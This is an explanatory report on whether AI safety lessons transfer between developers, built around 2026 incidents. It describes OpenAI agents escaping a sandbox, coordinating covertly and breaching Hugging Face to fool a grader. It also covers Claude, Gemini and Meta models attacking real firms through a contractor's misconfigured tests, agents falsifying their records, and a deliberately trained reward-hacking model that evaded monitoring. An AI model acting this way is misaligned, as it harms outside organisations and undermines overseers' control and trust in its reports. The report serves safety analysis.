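# Whether safety lessons from one AI developer carry over to others, and the norms proposed where safety responsibility is concentrated

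## What it means for a safety lesson to carry over between developers

A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Sometimes one of them finds that a model misbehaves or that a safeguard fails. The finding is a safety lesson if it could change how a developer trains, tests or deploys models, and it may concern the failure itself, its cause or its remedy. The lesson carries over if it also holds for another developer's models or practices. Whether it does may not be obvious, because developers build their models by similar but not identical methods, and outsiders rarely know how similar those methods are.

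The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warned of risks "that extend beyond OpenAI". ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed hacking during tests.

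### How developers make and test a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a developer feeds a model vast amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and the model learns general patterns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which partly explains why so few companies do it.

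Post-training then shapes the model for use. The developer may show it examples of good answers, and will usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards whatever earned a high score. The score can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Sometimes a model engages in reward hacking, meaning it earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by tampering with the check. Reward hacking is one form of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend. Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to make the model decline dangerous requests and stay within its instructions.

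Between rounds of post-training, developers evaluate the model by testing what it can do and how it behaves. Some evaluations are lists of questions. Others give the model a computer and a task. A cyber evaluation tests the model's hacking ability, often by asking it to find hidden information on a mock network. These exercises run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions away from real systems.

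During deployment, the company's staff or its customers use the model, usually with added instructions, filters and tools. The developer continues to monitor it. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them.

### Four kinds of lesson

A fault can arise at any of these stages or in the company that runs them. Safety lessons therefore fall into four kinds: those about model behaviour, training methods, testing infrastructure and organisation. Each kind depends on a different similarity between developers to carry over.

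A behavioural lesson is a claim that a model does a certain thing in a certain situation. For it to hold for another model, that model must resemble the original in whatever produces the behaviour, usually through similar data, similar training and enough capability to do the thing at all. There is some reason to expect such resemblance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match) between the forecasting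 errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests three possible reasons: overlapping internet data, similar training on human feedback and a common basic architecture.

These are mistakes in exams and forecasts, though, and a shared wrong answer is weak evidence of a shared tendency to cheat or deceive. Scores on actual safety tests can vary widely between models. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports averages from 52.4% to 86.2%. Agreement is also hard to measure. As *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) explains, whether models agree "too much" depends on what one thinks independent models would look like, and on which models and questions one compares. So a developer that hears of a rival's misbehaving model has a hypothesis about its own, which it can often check easily by running the same test. The lesson might not carry over if the developer's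 model is weaker or had different safety training, or if its product has filters that stop the behaviour before it does harm.

Lessons about training methods link a practice to a result, such as rewarding one behavior and the model learning another. They carry over to developers that use the same or a similar practice on a comparable starting model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a predominant recipe of pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, so much of the industry shares at least the outline. The details differ, and a different scoring rule or mix of tasks could be enough to change the result. Outsiders can't easily judge whether two developers' models are similar enough for a lesson to carry over. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong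 answer on 99.87% of the questions both had missed, and they knew of no public statement connecting the two. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, can also make companies' models related, and may pass faults between them.

Whether a lesson about testing infrastructure carries over depends on similarities outside the model, in the sandbox, the software installed in it, the network settings or the contractor that runs the exercise. The models need only be capable enough to exploit the weakness. If two companies use the same supplier or software package, one fault can be a common cause that makes both fail together. The lesson doesn't carry over to a company that uses a different product, has patched the fault or has stricter network settings that block it. Whether a lesson carries over is probably easiest to settle for infrastructure, because a company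 can look up what it runs.

Organisational lessons concern people and rules. For example, a team may see a warning and tell nobody with the authority to stop the run, or a company may keep a launch date despite a doubt about safety. A company with a different model and a different supplier is still exposed to these failures if it works under the same incentives, which are widespread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what is given up to make a system safe, often performance, and they argue that a higher tax gives companies a stronger incentive to go ahead unsafely. A rule that lets a named person halt a run could keep that incentive from leading to unsafe decisions, if people actually use it. No test on a model can show whether they would, so this kind of lesson is easy to dismiss.

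A single incident can yield several kinds of lessons. OpenAI traced its breach to model behaviour, training, test infrastructure and internal escalation. Some of these lessons may carry over to another developer while others do not. Suppose two companies' models both cheat on a coding test, one because its training rewarded cheating and the other because its instructions were ambiguous. The failure is the same, but correcting the reward will not help the second model.

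A lesson's usefulness to other developers also depends on how specific it is. The warning that sandboxes can leak applies to every developer but gives an engineer almost nothing to do. If the warning is that a particular version of a package lets a model reach the internet, it applies to fewer companies, but they can act on it the same day.

### When a lesson is false elsewhere, and when it never arrives

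An invented case shows two ways one developer's safety lesson can fail to help another. A developer called Alder finds that its coding model deletes tests when its code fails them. Alder traces this behavior to training, when the model could write to the folder that held the tests.

Birch, a competitor, keeps its tests on a separate machine that its model cannot reach. Alder's lesson may therefore not apply to Birch, however widely it is publicized. Birch needs evidence of whether it does, which it can get by running Alder's check on its own model.

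Cedar, another competitor, uses the same kind of folder as Alder. The lesson applies to Cedar, but either Alder hasn't shared it or Cedar's engineers have read about the problem and not fixed it. Further research by Alder would not help, because Cedar needs someone to tell it about the problem and someone on its own staff whose job is to change the folder.

A lesson like Cedar's first has to reach other developers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Outsiders' findings are also hard to spread. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but the recipients of reports did not pass them on by default, even though some flaws affect many developers' systems. Whoever discovers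 such a flaw has to report it to each company separately.

Organisations can also hear about a problem without fixing it. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines from a European association of safety and reliability specialists, divides learning into reporting, analysis, planning a correction, carrying it out and monitoring whether it worked. It considers learning ineffective unless every step is complete. The guidelines cite a study of Swedish railways in which almost one in five recommendations from accident investigators led to no corrective action, in some cases because the recipients thought the matter lay outside their mandate. Organisations may not learn reliably even from their own failures, let alone from those of others. The management study *Driven to Distraction* describes the research as inconclusive and even conflicting.

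From outside, Birch and Cedar can look the same, since both have heard of Alder's trouble and neither has changed anything. ESReDA treats an unexplained "that couldn't happen to us" as a symptom of poor learning. Birch could say this truthfully and explain why. A company that cannot name the difference that protects it, or has never checked that the difference is real, is in Cedar's position even if it believes it is safe. Some of the difficulty is not the company's fault, because a written account of an incident loses much of its context and the reader has to work out how it applies to another company's working conditions.

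### The case for and against concentration

The importance of passing safety lessons between companies depends partly on concentration, which is when a small number of organisations hold the safety knowledge, staff, access or testing capacity. Knowledge includes the unpublished record of what went wrong in past training runs, and staff are the people who worked on those runs. Access means permission to examine unreleased models, their inner workings or their training records, which only the developer can grant. Testing capacity is the computers, environments and specialists that a hard evaluation requires. It may belong to a developer or to an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. These forms of concentration tend to occur together, but one can exist without another. For example, a company could publish everything it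 knew about a failure and still be the only one able to reproduce it.

Concentrating safety responsibility in a few developers has several advantages. Failures that depend on high capability tend to appear first in the most capable models, so the people who train those models gain experience that nobody else has. They can also change a training run without negotiating for access to it. Coordination is simpler in a small group, since five organisations that all talk to each other directly need ten channels, while fifty need 1,225. A small group can also discuss an unfixed weakness with less risk that an attacker learns of it.

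But shared blind spots are a risk. Dung and Mai calculate that if ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten will fail together one time in ten, as often as a single technique would. The same reasoning applies to organisations. Three evaluators who each miss a given flaw one time in ten will all miss it once in a thousand times if they work independently, and far more often if they learned the same methods from the same people. Real evaluators fall somewhere between full independence and perfect overlap.

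Each participant may nonetheless have good reason to choose what everyone else uses. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts a result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave the group worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because everyone makes the same errors. Kim and colleagues saw a version of this when they used one AI model to grade others. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

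Companies that rely on the same component can all fail because of the same flaw. For the same reason, a lesson about that component carries over to all of them, and one repair can work for everyone.

Another objection to concentrating safety responsibility is that it creates conflicts of interest. A developer that finds a serious fault in its own model has to weigh disclosing it against the delay and embarrassment that could follow, and an evaluator that depends on the developer for access or fees has a reason to be lenient. Longpre and colleagues argue that outside researchers and users bring independence and a wider range of expertise. They also expect outsiders to find more flaws, and to find them faster, which weakens the claim that concentrating responsibility is quicker.

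A company that holds most of the relevant knowledge has reasons to protect its own models and customers, but no one there is responsible for warning a smaller developer, or a university group adapting an open-weight model, about a fault. Those groups may be the least able to find the fault themselves. If the fault is in the open-weight model itself, its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

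## OpenAI's Hugging Face breach and the reviews it prompted elsewhere

OpenAI had seen most of the factors behind the July 2026 breach before it happened. The company was running its models as agents, giving each copy a computer and a task to work through on its own. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software through a shared internal service, which some of them had been misusing since May.

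### From the first signs in May to disclosure on July 21

In its August technical report, OpenAI dates the first sign to May 8. An agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not download. The agent kept trying, and at one point tried and failed to reach the internet through the software service. On May 12 another agent, missing a different file, left a note on the service asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board among agents that should have been working separately. By May 26 some of them had reached the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

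On June 26 agents took administrator control of the service during ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation that tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents carried on until they overloaded the service late on July 4. On July 5 responders found signs of the takeover and took the service offline, and by July 6 they had closed the routes they knew about. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

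A day later the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet, through a previously unknown flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test. Using login credentials they found exposed online, they broke into parts of its production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on July 20, while investigating an alert about its internal systems, and told the public on July 21.

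The early July repairs addressed particular weaknesses in the service but did not change the agents' habit of looking for a way around any obstacle. The model that did most of the damage had been in training while the earlier message board was running. Another developer could fix every software flaw that OpenAI lists and still have a model with the same habit.

Hugging Face ran into a different problem when it tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events from the breach. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety guardrails could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials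 in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready in advance, though it doesn't treat the episode as an argument against guardrails. The lesson probably applies to any provider whose filters screen requests by content and cannot check who sent them.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI gave access, on terms it set, to two outside groups, the AI model evaluator METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

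Most of the agents had come to the message board after getting stuck. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and METR explains that some of the tasks are impossible because the software flaw can't be exploited. OpenAI calculated that the unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR's account of their motives is more complicated. Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its secret answers and could produce the right one for any task. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a joint effort to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer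 that read only OpenAI's version might conclude that it should lock up its answer keys, which would not have removed the main motive.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records. METR found fake outputs, all small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. He attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells to customers. Most of the rest came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI stopped all use of that model on July 25. Other companies therefore can't examine the model most responsible, and have to ask whether their own training would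 produce a similar one.

The investigation has gaps that limit what others can learn from it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives a slightly longer official window, from June 26, but says nearly all the transcripts it read came from July 7 or later. The signs in May and the quality of OpenAI's response were out of scope. The public has only OpenAI's own account of why several warnings had no effect, which is the organisational lesson. Because the transcripts were so long, METR also had to hand much of its reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

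### Anthropic searches its own records

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of those runs. Four affected the same organisation, and the other two each affected a different organisation. The earliest dated from April, three months before OpenAI's breach. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

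In each of these mock-network exercises, the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment.

The three models behaved differently once they encountered signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.

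Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. It went to great lengths to open an account there, even trying to find money for a phone number. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and then concluded that it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

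The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then identified the target as real and stopped its attack.

Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing but listed four differences between the two cases. Anthropic had found its incidents through its own review. Claude had used a connection that someone left open, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. Anthropic considered its case closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been given false information about where it was. Finally, Anthropic's most recent model had stopped when it realised the target was real.

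Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, rejected the third point. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* (2026), he calls alignment the important failure at both companies, because he thinks a model fails when it tries to attack something it should know is real, whether or not the sandbox holds. He also blames infrastructure and monitoring, and points out that neither company first had its models try their best to break out. The disagreement depends on whether Claude's belief that it was in a simulation was reasonable. If it was, closing the connection fixes most of the problem. If Claude believed it because it was convenient, a sealed sandbox would contain the model without correcting it, and the model might do something similar elsewhere.

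### Anthropic changes its reading

Anthropic moved towards the critics' view within weeks. On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it named two alignment failures alongside the operational one. The first was motivated reasoning (later called biased reasoning), in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a long assessment published on September 9, Anthropic regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said about them.

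The assessment rests partly on experiments with the original transcripts. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the PyPI incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The researchers also restarted Mythos 5 partway through the transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point in the transcript, this raised the share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the harmful steps about as often as before. It abandoned that approach only when told outright that the server was on the public internet.

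Extra evidence that the company was real did not change Opus 4.7's behavior, which is unsurprising because the model already believed it. But when researchers inserted a notice saying that access was not permitted, the rate at which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real site fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring on replay, because when it was restarted from the moment it had originally backed away, it backed away again only about 5.5% of the time.

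Two of the four differences Anthropic claimed therefore still hold: it found the incidents itself, and its models used access that was already open to them. Anthropic has largely withdrawn the claim that the failure was mainly operational, and its newest model's good behaviour may have been luck.

The first review was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, which was to carry out its own investigation, and discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software prevented this, and it tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outside party's machine and read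 one person's private information. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it now considers its choice between two trained versions of the model a mistake. One had practised on early versions of tasks that reward a model for accepting that something can't be done. Anthropic chose the other, partly because employees found it much more usable and partly because the company suspected that the tasks made the model lazy. Both had scored within the normal range on Anthropic's alignment tests. This is an example of the "safety tax" that Dung and Mai describe, and any company that sells a model to impatient users faces the same choice.

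Anthropic's changes in August drew on both companies' failures. Its own incidents had shown that it relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and OpenAI's had shown that even a sealed sandbox might not hold. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation, although it had found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's sandboxes to reach outside systems. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of that training was still paused at the end of August.

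Outside companies that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now follow a list of practices. They must cut off internet access by default and check that it is cut off before each evaluation. They should let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. Prompts must state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable. This last requirement may be the most widely useful, since it can be applied to any developer's models, and OpenAI's agents and the models in at least three of Anthropic's four incidents went out of bounds after failing to make progress on the task as set.

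### A model trained to cheat

Anthropic also tested a possible cause that the two companies might share, reward hacking, which it had long worried about in its own training. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems including cheating and broken instructions. Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks to see what it might become without such efforts, and described the work in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*.

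They started with an Opus-class model, the size Anthropic sells under that name, and trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning in 80 environments, each a set of tasks with a way to score them. All 80 came from Anthropic's real training. In some, a model had already cheated during a training run, and in the others a quality review had found that cheating was possible. The researchers named the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

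Hacker-Opus then faced three simulated cyber evaluations, in which another language model generated the responses of the computers Hacker-Opus was attacking. One drew on an incident involving Mythos 5 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had reported. Hacker-Opus was told at the start that it had real internet access and that nothing outside the exercise was a permitted target. It attacked outside systems anyway, even after describing them as real.

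In another simulation, which followed the OpenAI incident, Hacker-Opus attacked the service that supplied its software, stole credentials, spread through the network and tried to use Hugging Face to get the answer key. It also tried to take over the grader. In the remaining simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site appeared to be real and then attacked it.

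Before its training on the 80 environments, the same model never made an unauthorised attack. Anthropic also ran the simulations on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. In September it reported results from a simplified version of the OpenAI scenario, which made the hacking deliberately easy in order to measure willingness more than skill. Eight production models, including Mythos 5, attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 0% of runs. The model trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from roughly 26% to 52%.

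Outside cyber evaluations, Hacker-Opus tampered with its own reward, gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Yet it appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. They warn that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed the problem. A developer could have trained a model like this by accident and still have reassuring test results.

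OpenAI's records support the same conclusion. When the company reviewed the training runs behind its research model, it found that cheating had increased as training went on, and in one run so had attempts to probe surrounding systems. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating directly. One agent, asked to recreate a hidden program, found a way to copy it and received a positive score. This evidence comes from the real incident but is only a correlation, whereas in Anthropic's simulation the researchers changed the training and the attacks appeared. Together, the two findings make a fairly good case that rewarded cheating can lead to this kind of conduct in more than one company's models.

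OpenAI considers reward hacking present in all current frontier language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions agents that tried other commands when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), METR had already documented dozens more cases of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies. Reward hacking may not always lead to broader misalignment, however. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute of an earlier Anthropic result on this link, and its title refers to only "some" such misalignment.

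The experiment cannot show that reward hacking caused OpenAI's breach. OpenAI's model had also learned persistence and teamwork, and it faced impossible tasks alongside hundreds of other agents that could help. Qi and colleagues claim only that reward hacking is a "plausible risk factor". Their model trained on a high concentration of flawed environments, so the result doesn't show how many a developer can safely leave in an ordinary training run. The comparisons with the untrained and public models also don't separate the effect of cheating from that of additional reinforcement learning. Giving a model the same amount of training on repaired versions of the 80 environments would test this better. Every model in the experiment was a version of Claude, and another developer's safety training might make its models more or less resistant.

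It also leaves Anthropic's own worst incident largely unexplained. Mythos 5 never attacked Hugging Face in the simulation, but it had uploaded malware to the real internet. Anthropic looked for mild forms of biased reasoning in its training records and found that they did not become more common as training went on. If a company replays a competitor's incident and its model doesn't repeat the failure, the company has learned that the model doesn't fail in that way under those conditions, but the model may still fail in another way.

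### Why a small developer may never see the problem itself

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every cyber evaluation run at another company independently carried the same risk, the chance of at least one incident in 1,000 runs would be 1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^1,000, or about 4%. The company would need around 16,000 runs for a 50% chance of at least one incident, and about 70,000 for a 95% chance.

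A clean record would not reassure a small developer much either. If it found no incidents in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as one in 330 at the usual 95% confidence level, about 70 times the rate at Anthropic. Small developers therefore depend on larger ones to tell them what to look for. Anthropic depended on OpenAI in the same way, even though it had far more runs and already had the evidence in its files.

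These figures are only illustrative, because the one-in-23,500 rate doesn't apply to AI models in general and is uncertain even for Claude. Mowshowitz writes as if all 141,006 runs had open internet access, but Anthropic says only that Claude could have obtained it. The search behind the rate also missed some transcripts. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise with the same unlucky company name, and counting three incidents instead of six runs cuts the small developer's chance to about 2%. Dividing all seven known runs by the 481 million transcripts in the later search gives a rate of one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking.

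The test set-up can change the rate far more than that. A company whose models can't break out of their sandbox has a rate of zero. At OpenAI, about 700 agents joined the attack out of what METR describes as tens of thousands launched. Even if the total had been 100,000, the rate would be about one in 143, more than 150 times Anthropic's. OpenAI's agents were also not independent, because each one that found a way forward could post it for the others.

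A detailed disclosure improves a small developer's chance of finding the same behaviour, because the developer can recreate the conditions instead of waiting for them to arise by chance. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and had an automated tester press the model towards misbehaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5, the best-behaved of the eight models tested, did so in 12%. At that rate, a developer would have about a 96% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 25 runs. These rates are probably higher than ordinary use would produce, and any model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct. But almost any company could carry out 25 runs, provided that someone has published the details needed to set them up.

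## One testing contractor behind incidents at four developers

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked real companies from test environments built by Irregular, which traces the cases to one fault in its own set-up. In these tests, the connection to the internet was already open, unlike in the unrelated Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI's models got out of a sealed sandbox through an unknown flaw.

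### What Irregular was testing

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023. The Tel Aviv company tests AI models' hacking ability before their developers release them. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian account of CNBC's reporting, reports that Irregular has about 35 employees and was valued at $450 million last year. Irregular builds mock company networks and sets models to attack them, with some of the usual safeguards off so that the test measures what a model can do.

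Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company's own account, describes a typical job as running thousands of simulations or more within 48 to 72 hours. It focuses on an exercise that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a medium-sized company's production database. The model had to survey the company's systems, find private keys, extract data and try to avoid detection. The instructions gave the model the fictional company's name and the internal network addresses of the simulated version.

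The test machines mistakenly had live internet access, although the models' instructions stated otherwise. The fictional company also shared its name with a real website, a match that Irregular's usual background check had missed. A model that got stuck on the simulated company could therefore look up the name and find the real site. That site was poorly defended, and Irregular believes most frontier models could have broken into it easily.

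Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July. Irregular argues that some hacking tests need internet access because real attackers use the internet. But here the instructions and the environment contradicted each other, and nobody checked one against the other.

The open connection affected more than this one exercise. Irregular writes that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", but that can only be true of the shared name. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July came from three different scenarios, and only one of them involved a real company with the fictional company's name. The January incident that Anthropic found later also took place in an exercise by the same contractor. Changing the fictional company's name but leaving the connection open would have prevented only some of the attacks.

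### Four disclosures in seven weeks

On July 27, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29, and says it told all the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic published its account on July 30, OpenAI on August 4 and Meta on August 5. Google did not publicly confirm its case until September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

According to OpenAI (2026), its model attacked the real website that shared the target's name, apparently by exploiting a basic security weakness, and then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was not finished.

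Meta gave less detail. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, by Pardesi and Dey, quotes a statement from Meta that the model exploited a weakness in an outside service in a way similar to the cases already reported. The article also cites a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the breached company's internal systems. Meta had learned of the incident from Irregular and promised a full retrospective once it had established the facts.

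Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that in one run the model guessed a password at a real company that shared the fictional target's name. In the other two, it searched the web for that name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories, and used them. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model stopped in all three instances.

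The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google stayed silent publicly because the model did no damage and disconnected once it detected the mistake. The company compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme in which a firm invites outsiders to find its security flaws and pays them for it. The comparison is weak because the three firms had issued no such invitation. Google did inform them and federal authorities, but a private notice to the victims gave other developers nothing they could use to check their own tests.

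Anthropic has given by far the fullest account, and what it has disclosed has grown more serious over time. In September it added that Claude Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Adding up the four companies' figures would probably overstate the number of victims. Irregular writes that models from a few of its customers targeted the same real website, so at least some of the disclosures seem to describe attacks on the same company.

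### The missing count

Irregular ran the tests for all four developers, so it could have established how many attacks and victims there were. Its August statement says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but gives no total. It describes the later disclosures as "not materially separate incidents" because they had the same underlying cause.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also noted that the statement gives three explanations for the shared name: human oversight, a little-known website that the check missed, and a clash with a site registered after the test was built. Each requires a different repair. One of Irregular's proposals, checking names again before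 each run, directly addresses only a site that became relevant after the test was built. Woodward also criticised the lack of dates, of named people responsible for the repairs, and of a standard by which outsiders could tell whether the repairs had worked.

The count matters for judging the models, but isn't needed to close the connection. To judge the models, a reader would need to know how many runs at each developer had internet access, in how many the model went looking outside the exercise, and in how many it attacked. Anthropic has published enough figures to estimate a rate for its own models, and its six runs in 141,006 fit Irregular's upper limit. OpenAI, Meta and Google have given no comparable figures.

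Irregular also said in its statement that it had waited until all relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google did not comment until September. Either that sentence was wrong or Irregular did not count Google as relevant, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that it notified all relevant developers in July. Anyone who relied on that sentence in August would have concluded that only three developers were involved.

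It is uncertain whether a fifth developer was affected. When Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked about other clients on August 7, a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give details. When Google confirmed its case six weeks later, four developers were publicly known to be affected. Attacks were so rare that another client could have had the same open connection without seeing one.

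### Similar models or a faulty supplier

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, writes that if four developers independently lost control of four models, the story is about what models can do, but if one test environment was misconfigured, it is about how developers manage a supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes the second view and places the problem in the supply chain for evaluations.

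The supplier's fault explains why the attacks all started in one contractor's exercises, why models from different companies reached the same obscure website, and why the false statement about internet access appears in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts. In a very large search of its other records, Anthropic found nothing as serious from any other source. It also believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if Irregular's environments had been sealed as intended.

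The open connection made the attacks possible, but this fault cannot explain why some models left the simulation and others, on the same machines, did not. According to Irregular, the models stayed inside the simulation, where their instructions had told them to look, in the vast majority of runs of the exercise with the shared name.

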